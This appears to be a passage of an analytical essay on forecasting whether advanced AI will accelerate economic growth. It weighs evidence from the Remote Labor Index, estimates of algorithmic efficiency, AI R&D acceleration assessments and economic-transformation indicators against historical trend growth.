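The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects such as architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it includes 240 projects, which are worth more than $140,000 in total and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work. The main result is the automation rate, the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's.

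The best rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026) and 41.3% in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Part of the progress came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* mentions for the July results.

By a rough calculation, such a measure can distinguish between competing forecasts much faster than GDP can. In July, a straight line through the first two results would have predicted about 22% for November, and constant exponential growth about 37%. If each forecast had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the November result favours the exponential one by nearly six to one. Equally strong evidence on whether GDP growth is 2% or 2.5% would take 55 years of data to collect, on average.

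As far as is known, nobody registered these two forecasts in July, so the example benefits from hindsight. The exponential curve would also pass 100% by spring 2027. But the method is sound, and AI researchers already use it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures.

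The link to GDP is much weaker. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test because it was unclear how gains on other benchmarks translated into economic value. The index solves only part of that problem, because it does not measure what share of GDP this kind of work makes up or how many clients actually switch to AI. If the share were 1% and AI cut the cost of the work by 90%, automating 41.3% of it would produce a one-time productivity gain of about 0.4%. If the share were 10%, the gain would be 3.7%.

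OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. This suggests that AI does not simply replace freelancers. An AI that can complete a project may change what clients ask for before it reduces what they spend.

### Algorithmic efficiency and research

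Gains in algorithmic efficiency reduce the computing power AI needs to reach a given level of performance. Models such as GATE use the rate of these gains as an input, but estimates of it vary widely. An often-cited 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues found a threefold gain each year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI Technical Governance Team, 2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Over two years, the lowest estimate implies a 9-fold gain and the highest a 3,600-fold gain.

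The high estimate measures how quickly later models catch up with a given capability. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the estimate depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of computing power relative to their abilities. The commenter expected that excluding them would give results similar to earlier ones.

Outsiders also have to guess how much computing power went into most models. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Anthropic's models have typically been too high. If the overestimates are larger for recent models than for older ones, outsiders have been underestimating algorithmic progress.

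Even the sixfold figure is much higher than the gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year implied by the studies behind GATE, which put halving times at 9 to 16 months. GATE seems to have underestimated algorithmic progress and greatly overestimated investment. A single score for the whole model would hide these opposite errors, so it makes more sense to score each part separately.

Algorithmic efficiency, however, is poor evidence about GDP. It tripled every year from 2012 to 2023, while US productivity growth stayed modest. A forecaster who expects 2% growth can accept that algorithmic progress is very fast and cite that decade as evidence that it has little effect on the wider economy.

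Research productivity is closer to the mechanism that produces explosive growth, in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, but it is harder to observe. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because progress also depends on other work and on computing power. A growth forecast would still have to estimate how much that faster progress raises GDP.

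METR had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of what they saw had several plausible interpretations. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a useful model for recording judgement when the data are secret. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures, including the share of AI research that AI performs. If several companies did this for a few years, forecasters could score their predictions against the published figures.

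Measurement gets harder as AI improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities used in AI research have already become harder to measure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists common causes: models reach the top of a benchmark's scale, test questions leak into training data, and developers optimise for the score. A benchmark may therefore stop being useful when a forecaster needs it, which makes it risky to rely on only one.

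### Does success on these measures predict GDP?

It does to a limited extent, as a simple example shows. Suppose a forecaster gives equal probability to three models:

- AI improves quickly and growth accelerates.
- AI improves quickly, but bottlenecks keep growth at 2%.
- AI improves slowly and growth stays at 2%.

If new results on AI capabilities are ten times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress, the probability of the slow-progress model falls from 33% to 5%, and the probability of each of the two fast-progress models rises to 48%. Only one of those two models predicts accelerating growth. Because both predict the same capability results, even very strong evidence of fast progress cannot raise the probability of accelerating growth above 50%.

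Capability measures therefore cannot settle what very capable AI would do to the economy, the question that most divided experts in Karger and colleagues' survey. Better tests would measure later effects, such as falling prices in industries that use AI heavily or faster research in fields other than AI. A model with strong bottlenecks would predict small effects there, even after AI became very capable.

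Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows twelve indicators of this kind for the United States. The lab fits a trend to each one up to 2019, simulates what would have happened if the trend had stopped at its 2010 level, and compares recent figures with the simulations. A result at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one from the 80th to the 95th as mild evidence.

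| Evidence in July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; energy use; two measures of how much capital contributes along supply chains |

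The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Six of the twelve indicators are at or above the 80th percentile, when chance alone would produce between two and three. But the two that count as strong evidence continue a rise that began long before generative AI. Because the simulations hold the trend flat, an indicator can count as strong evidence just by continuing to rise. The lab chose this approach deliberately because it considers a lasting rise relevant. The approach is less useful for testing between models, because extending the old trend would have predicted much the same result.

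The lab also had to leave out one indicator, the ratio of capital to output, because theory does not clearly predict whether it should rise or fall. William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, had proposed that it would rise, but the lab argues that it would eventually fall as each machine produced more. If a model can explain both a rise and a fall, neither is evidence for it, so modellers need to commit to a prediction before the data arrive.

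### Two readings of the record

One reading of the record is that forecasters should give the trend a heavy weight. US growth per head stayed close to 2% through electrification and computers, and forecasters who expected a higher trend often did badly, as in Britain after 2010. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2015) supports this reading. Its growth model allows for an AI-driven acceleration, but its tests on economic data suggested that one was not near.

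Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, gives a similar answer. Growth has not had a lasting acceleration in the roughly fifteen decades since 1870, so the chance of one in the next decade is 1 in 17, or about 6%, which is low but not negligible.

On a rival reading, the record is uninformative because the models never explained trend growth. They did well by assuming it was constant, in years when nothing like advanced AI existed. Laplace's rule treats every decade as alike, but someone who expects AI to replace labour would deny that they are. A participant in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, similarly criticised Nordhaus's tests for relying on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular view of technological change. Potlogea and Ho also find it hard to justify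 the views of highly confident sceptics.

Nordhaus and his critics argued about growth data and theory, not central-bank forecasts, so applying either view to the central-bank record is an inference. That record most clearly supports forecasting that the trend will continue for the next few years, as long as AI has not yet replaced much labour. British forecasters were too optimistic, but American forecasters were slow to recognise the acceleration of the 1990s, so past errors are no reason to assume that people who predict a change in trend are always too optimistic.

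However, an uninformative record does not make explosive growth likely. Its probability has to be estimated from something else, such as growth theory and evidence about AI. Growth theory has a similar weakness. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against high confidence in their own estimate of about 50%, because it extends economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested them.
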